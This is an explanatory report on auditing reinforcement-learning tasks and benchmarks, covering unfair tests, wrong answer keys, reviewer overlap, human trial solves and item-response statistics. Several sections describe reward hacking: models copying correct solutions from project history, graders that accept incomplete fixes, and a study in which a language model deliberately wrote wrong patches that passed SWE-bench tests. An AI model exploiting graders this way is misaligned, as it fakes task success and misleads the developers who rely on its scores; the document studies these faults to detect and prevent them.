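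The 59.4 percent rate applies only to the sample, not to all 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are a common reason for such failures, so the sample contained far more unfair tests than a random one would. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4 percent. Given the engineers' judgements, this is the minimum, and the true rate is probably higher.

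One reason to expect a higher rate is that models can sometimes pass an unfair task from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered which version of the software had introduced the parameter. A task like this can have a high pass rate and still be unfair to anyone who hasn't seen the answer.

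The sample was also poorly suited to finding false passes. If a grader accepts half-finished fixes, a strong model will pass easily, so the task won't be among the 138. To find lenient graders, an auditor needs to examine tasks that models usually pass.

These results are discouraging because the 2024 developers had to look specifically for unfair tests. Three developers examined each of the 82 tasks, and none gave any of them a severe score. The engineers in 2026 had the advantage of knowing that a strong model kept failing, which is a good reason to look harder. They may also have been able to study its failed attempts, as reviewers did in OpenAI's next audit.

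### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had by then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which also used tasks from the history of software projects. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI ran an automated filter over the prompts, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, and OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways.

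In the first, AI agents investigated each task and could run the tests, inspect other files and study how models had failed. After several independent investigations of a task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the second, five trained software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

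The faults fell mainly into four categories:

- Overly strict tests insist on details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose prompt specified one space but whose hidden test required two.

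In 74 percent of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories. The largest disagreement was over low-coverage tests, which engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1 percent (about 30 tasks) for the agents. Engineers were also more likely to find several faults in one task.

OpenAI thinks the agents were conservative and undercounted overlapping faults. That is plausible, but the engineers may have been too strict. The agents could study the surrounding code, which sometimes supplies a requirement that the prompt leaves out. No third group reviewed every task to establish who was right. A buyer would be wise to keep people involved in checking for false passes, since the agents reported the fewest problems of this kind and errors here do the most damage in training.

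Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so both totals exclude any faults the filter missed. The four main categories also don't cover leaked solutions. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the correct solution from a project's history.

OpenAI partly blames the source of the tasks, since programmers never meant their issues and tests to serve as a prompt and a grader. A contractor who writes the prompt and grader together should produce fewer mismatches, so the rates for purchased tasks may be lower. But the contractor's code has never had to work in a real project, and it may have other kinds of faults.

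### How much another reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of faulty tasks, and their misses are independent, both will miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). Three reviewers would all miss 6.4 percent, and five would all miss about 1 percent. On this calculation, a buyer can make the share of missed faulty tasks as small as it likes by paying for more reviewers.

The results from SWE-bench show why this may be too optimistic. The 2024 screening removed about 1,160 tasks, and the 2026 audit found another 82 that should have been removed. Even if every removed task was faulty, the developers caught only 1,160 of 1,242 faulty tasks, so they missed at least 6.6 percent. Three independent reviewers who each missed 40 percent would together have missed about the same share. So would three much better reviewers who all missed the same tasks, but then adding a fourth would have helped very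 little.

Suppose one fifth of faults are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer misses a quarter of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 40 percent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), but extra reviewers now help only with the visible faults.

| Reviewers per task | Faults missed if reviewers err independently | Faults missed if one fifth are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
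| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% |

A buyer who measured only how well individual reviewers perform could not tell these two situations apart.

Reviewers may share a blind spot if they all see the reference solution first, because it can make the prompt seem clearer than it is. Reviewers who answer the same questionnaire will neglect whatever it leaves out, as the SWE-bench developers may have neglected lenient tests. Several copies of one language model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, especially if that model helped write the task. Giving reviewers different jobs is therefore better than adding more reviewers who do the same job. For example, one could see only the prompt while another compares the tests with it.

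Extra reviewers also reject more sound tasks. Suppose 300 tasks in a batch of 1,000 are faulty, and each reviewer wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. If reviewers err independently and a flag from any of three removes a task, the buyer misses only about 19 faulty tasks but discards about 190 sound ones (700 × (1 − 0.9³)), worth $38,000 to $380,000 at $200 to $2,000 each. If removal takes two flags, the buyer discards only about 20 sound tasks but keeps about 106 faulty ones.

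OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that its rule of dropping a task after a single flag was probably overzealous, but the rule made sense for a benchmark that needed only 500 tasks. A buyer who has paid for every task would do better to recheck a task after a single flag, much as OpenAI did in 2026, when another team rechecked each reported fault.

### Having a person attempt the task

METR used to pay outside contributors a bounty for new tasks. It usually required someone to complete each task, rather than only read it, with the resources an AI agent would have. METR's *Quality Assurance* explains that first versions often have bugs, such as important files that are missing or a loophole that lets the agent cheat.

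The tester cannot be the task's author or know anything about the intended solution beyond what is in the prompt. They should be fairly skilled in the field, which for software means at least a few years of programming. They work in an environment as close as possible to the agent's, with the same files, software and restrictions, including any lack of internet access. They may use AI tools but must list them.

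The tester times the work, records progress at regular intervals (every 30 minutes, for example) and saves intermediate versions of the code. Afterwards they answer review questions. These records make it much harder for the tester to skim the task and report that it was fine. OCR had only a few ambiguous notes from the person who sat its literature paper, whereas a METR tester leaves a solution that the buyer can run through the grader.

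That run could have exposed both examples from OpenAI's 2026 audit. A tester who fixed the diagram tool would probably have chosen a different function name and failed at once. A tester who fixed the one bug in the description would have failed the tests for the other two bugs. Neither would have needed to spot anything unusual in the test code. Because testers work without the reference solution, their results are also evidence of whether that solution is right.

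A full trial can take days, so METR allowed a shorter version for very long tasks. The tester reads the instructions, explores the environment, notes anything missing or confusing, and describes how they would proceed. They can be given hints or partial solutions to save time. Tasks already used elsewhere, such as homework assignments, could skip the full trial. Their authors still had to start the environment, check that everything worked, and ideally submit an invalid solution, a partly correct one and their best one to see whether each got the expected score. Submitting these solutions takes little time and directly tests for false passes, so it seems worth doing for every task.

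METR's payment rules gave task authors and testers a reason to approve doubtful tasks. The author found the tester, the two could split the bounty however they liked, and in most cases the author could not collect it without a documented trial. A developer that buys from a vendor can avoid this by choosing and paying the testers itself.

One successful trial shows that a task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one honest solution. It doesn't show that the grader accepts other good solutions. It also doesn't show that the grader resists cheating, because a conscientious tester is trying to do the task honestly.

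### Which faults need more than a reader

Reading works best when the evidence is in the text and the reviewer can compare two parts of the task. For example, a reviewer who compares the prompt with the test can easily see that the test expects two spaces where the prompt asks for one. The hardest faults to find by reading are those in software that behaves differently from how it looks and those that show up only across many attempts.

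| Fault | How well reading works | What else would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt contradicts the tests | Well, if the reviewer compares them line by line | An attempt by someone who follows the prompt exactly |
| Prompt omits something that the tests require | Fairly well, but reviewers who know the answer may overlook it | An attempt by someone who hasn't seen the answer |
| Tests reject other valid solutions | Unevenly, as SWE-bench showed | Several correct solutions that use different methods |
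| Tests accept incomplete work | Unevenly, and reviewers may not think to look | Deliberately incomplete solutions |
| Missing files or broken software | Poorly | Starting the environment and running the reference solution |
| Tests that pass and fail at random | Poorly | Running the same solution many times |
| Solution available in the environment | Poorly, unless the reviewer searches the files | Attempts to cheat, and records of how models passed |
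| LLM judge that favours long answers | Poorly | Comparing its scores with those of experts |

A buyer can save money by running the automatic checks first, rather than paying three accountants to read a task whose spreadsheet won't open. Reviewers should also have access to the working environment, so that when they suspect a test is too strict or too lenient, they can write a short solution to check.

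## Checking that the reference answer is right

A wrong reference answer affects every attempt at a task, because the grader marks them all against it. Exam boards check the answer key several times while they prepare an exam, and again after candidates have taken it but before anyone receives a score.

### How exam boards validate a key

A question's author is the first to check its answer. *Developing Test Content for the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009) describes this process for the US medical licensing exam. Staff edit each draft and return it to the author, who must confirm the correct answer again. The author then reads the question aloud at a three-day meeting, where a committee accepts, rewrites or deletes it. Committees typically accept at least 90 percent of questions at this stage, so a high acceptance rate after careful editing isn't in itself a sign of lax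 review.

An answer key can also go out of date. *MBE Test Development* (Hill, 2015) describes how the US bar exam for lawyers deals with this in its multiple-choice section. Committees of law professors, attorneys and judges review the chosen questions at two successive half-yearly meetings. Each time, they confirm that each question tests current law and that the listed answer is correct.

These checkers may already know the listed answer, so a stronger check is to have someone solve the question independently. *Tempting the Medicine Freaks* (Owen, 1985) draws on confidential review papers for the SAT, the American college admissions test, that had become evidence in a court case. Two or three colleagues of the person who assembled the test answered every question, recorded their choices and commented on anything that seemed wrong. Their doubts did not always lead to changes. One reviewer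 wrote of a listed answer, "Key a bit off, but OK." Owen, a critic of the testing company, points out that even a slight rewording could require an expensive new pretest, which gave the staff a reason to leave questions alone.

Candidates' answers can also point to a problem with the key. Schnabel (2018), in *The Science of Testing*, gives an example from the American Board of Ophthalmology. The answer marked correct is A, but only 30 percent of candidates choose it, while 50 percent choose B and 10 percent choose each of the other two options. Those who choose B tend to score well on the whole exam. An analyst would send this question to one or more ophthalmologists and ask them to look closely at B. If they decide that B is also correct, everyone who chose A or B gets credit. In rare cases the question is so unclear that all candidates get credit.

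For every option, analysts can calculate how strongly choosing it correlates with a high total score. *Score production and quantitative methods* (Himelfarb, Shotts and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with simulated answers. In one sound question, 78 percent of the simulated candidates choose the answer marked correct, and the correlation between choosing it and the total score is 0.27. The correlations for the three wrong options range from −0.16 to −0.37. A positive correlation for an option marked wrong suggests that the answer key is wrong or that the question has two right answers.

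Experts then decide whether a flagged question is sound. Bar exam staff analyse every scored question before they calculate final scores, and they call committee members about any that proved extremely hard or drew complaints from candidates. The members discuss whether the question was misleading and confirm that the scoring system holds the correct answer. At the American Board of Internal Medicine, the committee's chair reviews flagged questions, and the board drops any that lack a single best answer (ABIM, 2024).

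A buyer of RL tasks can follow the same order before training starts. Solvers who haven't seen the reference answer attempt the task, the buyer compares their answers with the reference answer, and an expert settles any disagreements. The expert should see the competing answers without knowing which one the contractor supplied.

### The SAT question with no correct option

The May 1982 SAT, whose review papers Owen obtained, included a question about two circles. Circle A has one third the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of it. How many revolutions has A made when its centre first returns to its starting point? The options were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9, and the key was 3.

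The question's author presumably reasoned that B's circumference is three times A's, so A must turn three times. That would be right if A rolled along a straight line as long as B's circumference. But a rolling circle turns once each time its centre travels a distance equal to its own circumference. If A has radius 1, its centre moves around a circle of radius 1 + 3 = 4. The centre travels 8π and A's circumference is 2π, so A makes four revolutions. Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* demonstrates the effect with two quarters. When one rolls around the other, it turns twice, although most people expect it to turn once.

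Three high-school students in New York separately noticed the mistake. The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, rescored 300,000 students' maths tests without the question (*Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored*, Education Week, 1982). Most scores stayed the same, but some could change by up to 10 points on the 200-to-800 scale. The College Board also had to warn 3,000 colleges that had already received some of the old scores.

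Staff at the testing company later investigated the question in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* (Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers, 1983). They studied the answers of more than 100,000 candidates and ran two small studies with a physical model. They concluded that the question was ambiguous because it did not specify a frame of reference, though almost nobody had noticed this. Someone who turned along with the line joining the two centres would see A rotate only three times.

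The company usually pretested every new question and had colleagues answer the assembled test, so this question presumably passed both checks. Neither check works well when competent people naturally make the same mistake. The colleagues would probably also have answered 3. Strong students would have chosen 3 more often than weak ones, making the wrong key look correct in the pretest statistics. Students who worked out the correct answer, 4, could not record it because it was not an option.

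RL tasks usually have an advantage here because the model writes its own answer. A buyer who reads the failed attempts, rather than checking only the pass rate, would see any that gave 4.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

For reference answers, too, the best evidence comes from public question sets. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected from specialists. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, released an audit of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29 percent of the answers.

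For one question, about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, the reference answer was oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and chemists expect it to be a solid. FutureHouse partly blamed how the benchmark's makers collected questions. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and reviewers did not have to fully verify a contributor's reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes.

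The makers replied with their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since an expert can disagree with an answer that the literature supports, and some of the questions may be scientifically disputed. But even the lower figure is high for reference answers.

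FutureHouse released a subset of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks, and the benchmark's makers announced a version that they would keep revising. Another team's *HLE-Verified* (2026) went through the entire benchmark, accepting 641 questions as they stood, revising 1,170 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The revisions also covered faults in the wording and explanations, so these counts don't mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

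Selecting questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80 percent of the sound ones but never match a wrong key. If the collector keeps only the questions that models fail, all 50 with wrong keys remain, along with 190 of the 950 sound ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. A developer that asks vendors for tasks its model nearly always fails applies much the same filter.

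Easy questions can have wrong answer keys too. For example, researchers have corrected some of the answers in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

### How much a disagreement proves

When a solver disagrees with the answer key, the solver is often wrong. The calculation below uses invented but plausible figures.

Suppose a buyer has 10,000 tasks and 5 percent of the answer keys, or 500, are wrong. A solver correctly answers 90 percent of the 9,500 tasks with correct keys, so it disagrees with the key on the other 950. It also disagrees with 95 percent of the wrong keys, or 475, and repeats the author's mistake on the remaining 25. When the solver disagrees with a key, the chance that the key is wrong is therefore 475 in 1,425, or one in three.

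The check is still useful, because an expert who examines only the 1,425 disputed tasks will see 95 percent of the wrong keys. Where the solver agreed with the key, only about 0.3 percent of keys are wrong. But a buyer who automatically replaced each disputed key with the solver's answer would introduce twice as many errors as it removed.

Now suppose two solvers attempt every task, and we look for tasks where they give the same answer and it differs from the key. If each solver independently has a 90 percent chance of finding the right answer, both will find it on 81 percent of the 500 tasks with wrong keys, or 405 tasks. On a sound task, they can agree against the key only by making the same mistake. Both will be wrong on 1 percent of sound tasks. If they choose the same wrong answer a fifth of the time when both are wrong, they will share a mistake on 0.2 percent of sound tasks, or 19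 tasks.

Two closely related models may share mistakes far more often. The last row of the table covers the case where they do so on 5 percent of sound tasks and the other figures stay the same.

| Result | Tasks with a wrong key | Tasks with a right key | Chance that the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solver disagrees with the key | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| Two solvers with independent errors give the same other answer | 405 | 19 | 96% |
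| Two related solvers give the same other answer | 405 | 475 | 46% |

If two solvers agree on an answer, the second solver's agreement nearly settles whether the answer is right when the solvers are independent, but adds little when they are related. The buyer can't tell which case applies from the agreement alone.

Before relying on a pair of models to check answers, a buyer can run both on tasks whose answers experts have already confirmed and count how often they give the same wrong answer. Models from different developers may share fewer mistakes, but they may still have learned the same misconception from the same public text. Using different methods could help more. For a financial task, one solver could calculate the figure from the raw records with code while a person looks it up in the company's published accounts.

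Using a checker related to the model that wrote the task causes a less visible problem. Suppose a contractor used a language model to produce the key, and a checker from the same family repeats 70 percent of its mistakes. The checker then flags only 150 of the 500 wrong keys. Among the tasks where its answer matches the key, 3.9 percent of the keys are still wrong, hardly better than the original 5 percent. A vendor who sold only those tasks could truthfully report that a model had confirmed every answer.

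The rolling circle question shows that people can share mistakes in the same way. The example assumes that a solver disagrees with 95 percent of wrong keys, but almost everyone would have agreed with the wrong key to this question. Adding more solvers of the same kind would have made the College Board more confident in a wrong answer.

### Tasks with many correct solutions

Two programmers who fix the same bug will usually write different code, so a buyer can't simply compare their answers. The buyer can start by running the reference solution through the task's own grader. SWE-bench's builders did this for every task, but a buyer should repeat it on its own machines because a solution that passed in one software setup may fail in another. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) selected 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had to drop one because its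 reference solution failed in the audit's own setup.

The buyer should also repeat the check whenever someone changes the tests. Rajan asked a language model to write extra tests that would block known exploits, and 61.9 percent of them failed on the reference solution. Adding those tests without running them could have made good tasks impossible to solve. SWEPatchTest, a project that Rajan cites, found that only 9.21 percent of test suites written by language models both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

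Passing this check shows only that the reference and the grader agree. If a contractor takes revenue from the wrong year and stores the resulting growth rate as the answer, the reference will still pass. The check also proves little if the reference solution just prints the final answer, because the solution could then pass even when a necessary file is missing. The solution should work out the answer from the files the model will have.

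Next, the buyer can try other correct solutions. For an SAT question from May 2019, the College Board's published list of acceptable answers contained the whole numbers from 10 to 14, so the scoring marked 12.5 wrong although it was also correct. Compass Prep, a tutoring company, says one of its tutors disputed the list after going through the report with a student. Confirming the listed answers one by one would not have exposed the fault, because they were all right and the fault only appeared when someone submitted a correct answer that wasn't listed.

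For an RL task, the blind solver's work can help check the reference answer, and a second solver could use a different method. When the grader rejects one of these solutions, an expert needs to decide whether the solution is wrong, the grader is too strict or the prompt is unclear. It is encouraging if the grader accepts both solutions, but it might still reject a correct solution that uses a third approach.

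The reference may also contradict the task's instructions. Rajan found examples in SWE-smith, a collection of tasks whose builders inserted bugs into working code and had a language model describe each bug. The reference solution reverses the bug. The builders also released model attempts that had passed the tests, as training data for another model.

Rajan compared 873 of these attempts with the reference solutions. For each task, a language model wrote a short script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them the bug description covered. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference solution, discarded any input whose result varied, and then ran it on the attempt. Of the 873 attempts, 169 (19.4 percent) gave a different result from the reference on at least one input that the description covered.

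A difference in behaviour between an attempt and the reference solution doesn't show which one is wrong. A model reviewer judged that 60 of the 169 attempts were wrong fixes, 91 differed harmlessly and 18 were unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the attempt followed the description more closely than the reference solution did. A stricter grader that required exactly the same behaviour as the reference would have rejected those 15 attempts.

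The rate of 15 in 873, or 1.7 percent, probably understates the problem. Rajan examined only attempts that had passed the tests, so the sample excludes any that followed the description and failed the tests for doing so. No person checked the model's judgements. The method is still practical for a buyer because the script finds specific inputs on which two solutions differ, and an expert can check those against the prompt much faster than they can read all the code.

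### Tasks that no attempt passes

Exam boards can avoid many doubtful answer keys by discarding questions that most candidates get wrong. The medical licensing exam generally counts a pretested question only if more than 30 percent and fewer than 97 percent of candidates answer it correctly. A buyer of RL tasks has less freedom. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees set the minimum pass rate at only 2 or 3 percent, and one suggested including some tasks with a pass rate of zero. Wrong keys are hardest to tell from difficult tasks at these pass rates.

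If every attempt fails, the easiest next step is to run the reference solution. If that fails, the task or its software needs repair. If it passes, the buyer can compare the failed attempts. When 50 of 64 attempts give the same answer, there is reason to suspect the reference answer, although the model may be making the same mistake each time. If the answers are scattered, the task may be hard, or the prompt may leave out something that every attempt had to guess.

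A qualified person who passes a blind solve shows that the task is possible. If they fail, the buyer still doesn't know whether the task is impossible or just too hard for that person. An expert can then show the solver the reference solution and ask whether the prompt and files gave enough information to reach it. Until someone can answer that, the buyer has little reason to pay for the task or use compute on it.

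A wrong answer key can do more harm when the pass rate is slightly above zero than when it is zero. If every rollout fails, the task only wastes computing. But if two of 64 rollouts happen to repeat the contractor's mistake, training will reinforce it. Several interviewees wanted a minimum of one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. This task would meet that minimum, so someone should read the successful attempts before training begins.

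## Trying tasks out on models and reading the statistics

Exam bodies have experts review their questions and also pretest them on candidates. NBME does this within live exams, but Alpine Testing's *Ask A Psychometrician* (2017) describes a separate trial, called a beta exam, for certification exams. After the beta exam, staff delete the questions that performed badly, set aside those that experts might be able to fix, and keep the rest.

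A buyer of RL tasks can run a similar trial by having several models attempt every task in a batch. The results form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each task. Simple calculations on this grid can pick out tasks with odd results, but someone still has to find out why they are odd.

### Pass rate and item-rest correlation

The pass rate shows how hard a task is for the models in the trial, but it doesn't show whether the attempts that passed were the ones that should have.

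The item-rest correlation puts a number on discrimination, the link between success on one task and success on the others. An analyst counts each model's passes on all the other tasks (its rest score), then correlates this count with its result on the task in question, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The count leaves out the task itself, which would otherwise be correlated partly with itself. For a pass-or-fail task, the formula is:

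r = (M_pass − M_all) / SD × √(p / (1 − p))

M_pass is the average rest score of the models that passed, M_all is the average for all the models, SD is the standard deviation of the rest scores, and p is the pass rate. The result lies between −1 and 1. Exam developers commonly re-examine a question with a value below about 0.2.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculates this correlation for 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering school and university subjects. One question had a correlation of 0.84, so models that did better on the rest of the benchmark were much more likely to get it right. Two others had correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on these questions than weaker models did.

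### Why sound tasks should correlate

The Rasch model, the simplest in modern test theory, gives each test taker one number for ability (θ) and each task one number for difficulty (b). The chance of a pass is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one point higher, it passes 73 percent of the time, and if it is one point lower, 27 percent. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) fitted statistical models of this kind to coding agents' results on four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, so the method isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

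If a model's chance of passing each task rises with the same ability, results on any two tasks should correlate positively. Suppose half the models are weak and pass each of two tasks 20 percent of the time, while the other half are strong and pass each 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that, among models of equal strength, passing one task is unrelated to passing the other. Each task has an overall pass rate of 50 percent, so if the results were unrelated across all models, 25 percent would pass both. Instead, 34 percent do (half of 4 percent plus half of 64 percent), because the strong models account for most of the passes on both tasks.

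Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Models are commonly ranked by their average score. If that average captures all the information in the results about a model's ability, the Rasch model must hold, no two questions can be negatively correlated, and every question must correlate positively with the total score. A question that breaks this pattern is worth checking.

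The proof assumes that one ability underlies all the results. With several abilities, correlations stay positive as long as the abilities tend to go together and none of them makes any task harder. But a single accounting task among 200 coding tasks could have a negative correlation because the best coding models in the trial happen to be poor at accounting. The single-ability assumption is doubtful for safety benchmarks, where *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found two or three underlying abilities but could not determine which number was right. A buyer with a mixed batch should therefore calculate the correlations separately for each kind of task.

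Tasks can also correlate well for the wrong reason. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined 1,000 questions meant to test simple deduction, such as what Emily is afraid of, given that Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. Models' results on the questions clustered by the correct answer (sheep, mouse or cat, or wolf). Part of the difference between models apparently came from a tendency to name certain animals.

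### Ten models and three tasks

Suppose a buyer ranks ten models from 1 (weakest) to 10 (strongest) by their results on all the other tasks in a batch. If the buyer uses these ranks as rest scores, their average is 5.5 and their standard deviation is 2.87.

The models ranked 6 to 10 pass a sound task. Their average rank is 8 and the pass rate is 50 percent, so the correlation is (8 − 5.5) / 2.87 × √(0.5 / 0.5), or about 0.87.

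Another task has a wrong answer key. The stronger models find the correct answer and fail, while the three weakest, ranked 1 to 3, make the same mistake as the contractor and pass. Their average rank is 2, so the correlation is (2 − 5.5) / 2.87 × √(0.3 / 0.7), or about −0.80, which an analyst would notice at once.

The third task is hackable, and the models ranked 5 to 10 find the exploit. Their average rank is 7.5, so the correlation is (7.5 − 5.5) / 2.87 × √(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.85. By this measure, the task looks almost as good as the sound one, even though none of the models did the intended work.

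The table adds some less tidy cases.

| Task | Ranks of the models that pass | Pass rate | Item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 to 10 | 50% | 0.87 |
| Wrong key | 1 to 3 | 30% | −0.80 |
| Hackable, and the stronger models find the exploit | 5 to 10 | 60% | 0.85 |
| Hackable, but 8 to 10 solve it honestly | 2, 3, 5 and 8 to 10 | 60% | 0.28 |
| Hackable, and every model finds the exploit | 1 to 10 | 100% | Impossible to calculate |
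| Sound but very hard | 10 | 10% | 0.52 |
| Sound but very hard, with one lucky pass | 4 | 10% | −0.17 |

The last two rows matter because many buyers want tasks that their model rarely passes. With so few passes, one lucky attempt can turn a good correlation into a bad one. The statistics are therefore least reliable for these tasks, where it is also hardest to tell a wrong answer key from real difficulty.

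Ordinary correlations also understate how well two tasks agree if one is much harder than the other. Suppose ranks 6 to 10 pass one task and only ranks 9 and 10 pass another. Every model that passes the harder task also passes the easier one, as it should, yet the correlation is only 0.5. A scalability coefficient corrects for this by dividing the covariance of the two results by the largest covariance possible with those pass rates. The covariance is the share of models that pass both tasks minus the product of the two pass rates, which here is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This is also the maximum, so the coefficient is 1.

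The task with the wrong key has a coefficient of −1 when measured against the sound task in the table. The hackable task whose exploit is found by the models ranked 5 to 10 has a coefficient of 1. The correction makes the hackable task look even better.

### Results on public benchmarks

Truong and colleagues tried the method on nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. For every benchmark, they flagged the 50 questions with the lowest average correlation with the others, and people with relevant knowledge checked them. On one benchmark, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84 percent) were flawed, and the share was lower on the other eight.

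One of the nine was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Earlier researchers had labelled 88 of the 997 questions invalid, so a reviewer who picked 50 at random would expect to find four or five of them. Guided by the statistics, the expert found 16 invalid questions that the earlier researchers had missed. The earlier labels covered only ambiguous questions and wrong keys, but Truong and colleagues also looked for grading faults. A reviewer who read only the question and the key would have missed one such fault. The question asked for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars and gave its prices to the cent, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

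Such faults can greatly change a model's rank. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from last on the original GSM8K and second after the corrections.

A question from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, had a different fault. It asked, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird avoided the stereotype and scored better. An RL task with this fault would train a model to misunderstand its users.

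To reduce the experts' work, Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions. They gave it each question with its key and several models' answers, and it judged whether the question was valid and gave a short reason for an expert to check. They report 98 percent precision, so almost all the questions o1 called invalid really were. Of the 30 or so invalid questions, about 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. The test therefore shows that a model is good at noticing that "$7.00" and "$7" are the same, but it shows very little about whether a model can spot a wrong key. Precision also doesn't count the faults that a reviewer misses.

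Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a larger sample of 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They fitted two curves to each question, one on which the strongest models always match the key and one on which they never do, and flagged the questions that fitted the second better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent had wrong keys. Picking the questions with the lowest item-rest correlations is simpler and did just as well for the first 100 questions (98 percent for both methods), but its rate fell to 88 percent for the first 200. A buyer who can review only the most suspicious tasks therefore gains little from the more elaborate method. A language model judged which keys were wrong, so these percentages may include some of its mistakes.

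A flagged question can have a correct answer key, even when many models have tried it. Land and Bikel describe questions on which weak models guess almost at random while strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. The results look the same as they would if the key were wrong. A wrong key can also produce normal-looking statistics, as the key to the SAT question about rolling circles probably did.

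Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose a new measure for finding bad questions. For each pair of questions, they predict the score on one from the score on the other, using the best-fitting curve that never falls, and calculate how much of the variation the curve explains. They give this value a plus or minus sign to show the direction of the relationship, then average the values over all the pairs that include a given question. A question with a low average may be faulty.

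Hardy and colleagues tested how often each measure ranked a randomly chosen bad question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. On high-school maths questions, the new measure did so 91 percent of the time and the item-rest correlation 79 percent. On GSM8K and a selection from MMLU, the two were within a percentage point. With pass-or-fail scores the new measure is close to a squared correlation, so the small gains are unsurprising. It may be more useful for tasks that give partial credit. It takes only seconds to calculate and still did well in trials with 50 models and 200 questions. They warn that it does not identify the cause of a fault and that it may flag too many questions when a test measures several abilities.

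Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. For long tasks in which a model uses tools, the estimates can be very imprecise. *OpenGameEval* (2026) analysed 84 programming tasks in a game engine and found only seven that were clearly better than the median task at separating strong models from weak ones.

The statistics also depend on which models attempt the tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 134 sets of results that developers had submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard between 2023 and 2025. A standard measure of how consistently the tasks rank the entries was 0.994 out of 1 across all 134 entries. It was 0.475 among the top ten, because all ten passed 285 of the 500 tasks and all ten failed another 51. These 336 tasks did not distinguish among the top ten, but across all 134 entries they separated strong entries from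 weak ones better, on average, than the other 164 tasks did.

A vendor could therefore truthfully report excellent statistics from a trial on old, weak models. The buyer needs results from models close to the one it plans to train, to see whether the tasks are at a useful level of difficulty. It also needs results from weaker models, because a wrong answer key is easiest to notice when weak models do better than strong ones.

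### How hackable tasks look in the results

Rajan partly tested whether hackable tasks stand out. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan had two language models try to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. The stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 28 tasks. Rajan then looked up how the 134 leaderboard entries had done on all 49.

The entries passed the hackable tasks 63.5 percent of the time on average and the other tasks 25.7 percent. Among tasks people had rated as equally difficult, the gap was 28.6 percentage points, and 130 of the 134 entries did better on the hackable tasks. Rajan also picked 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty and patch size, and at most one had a gap as large.

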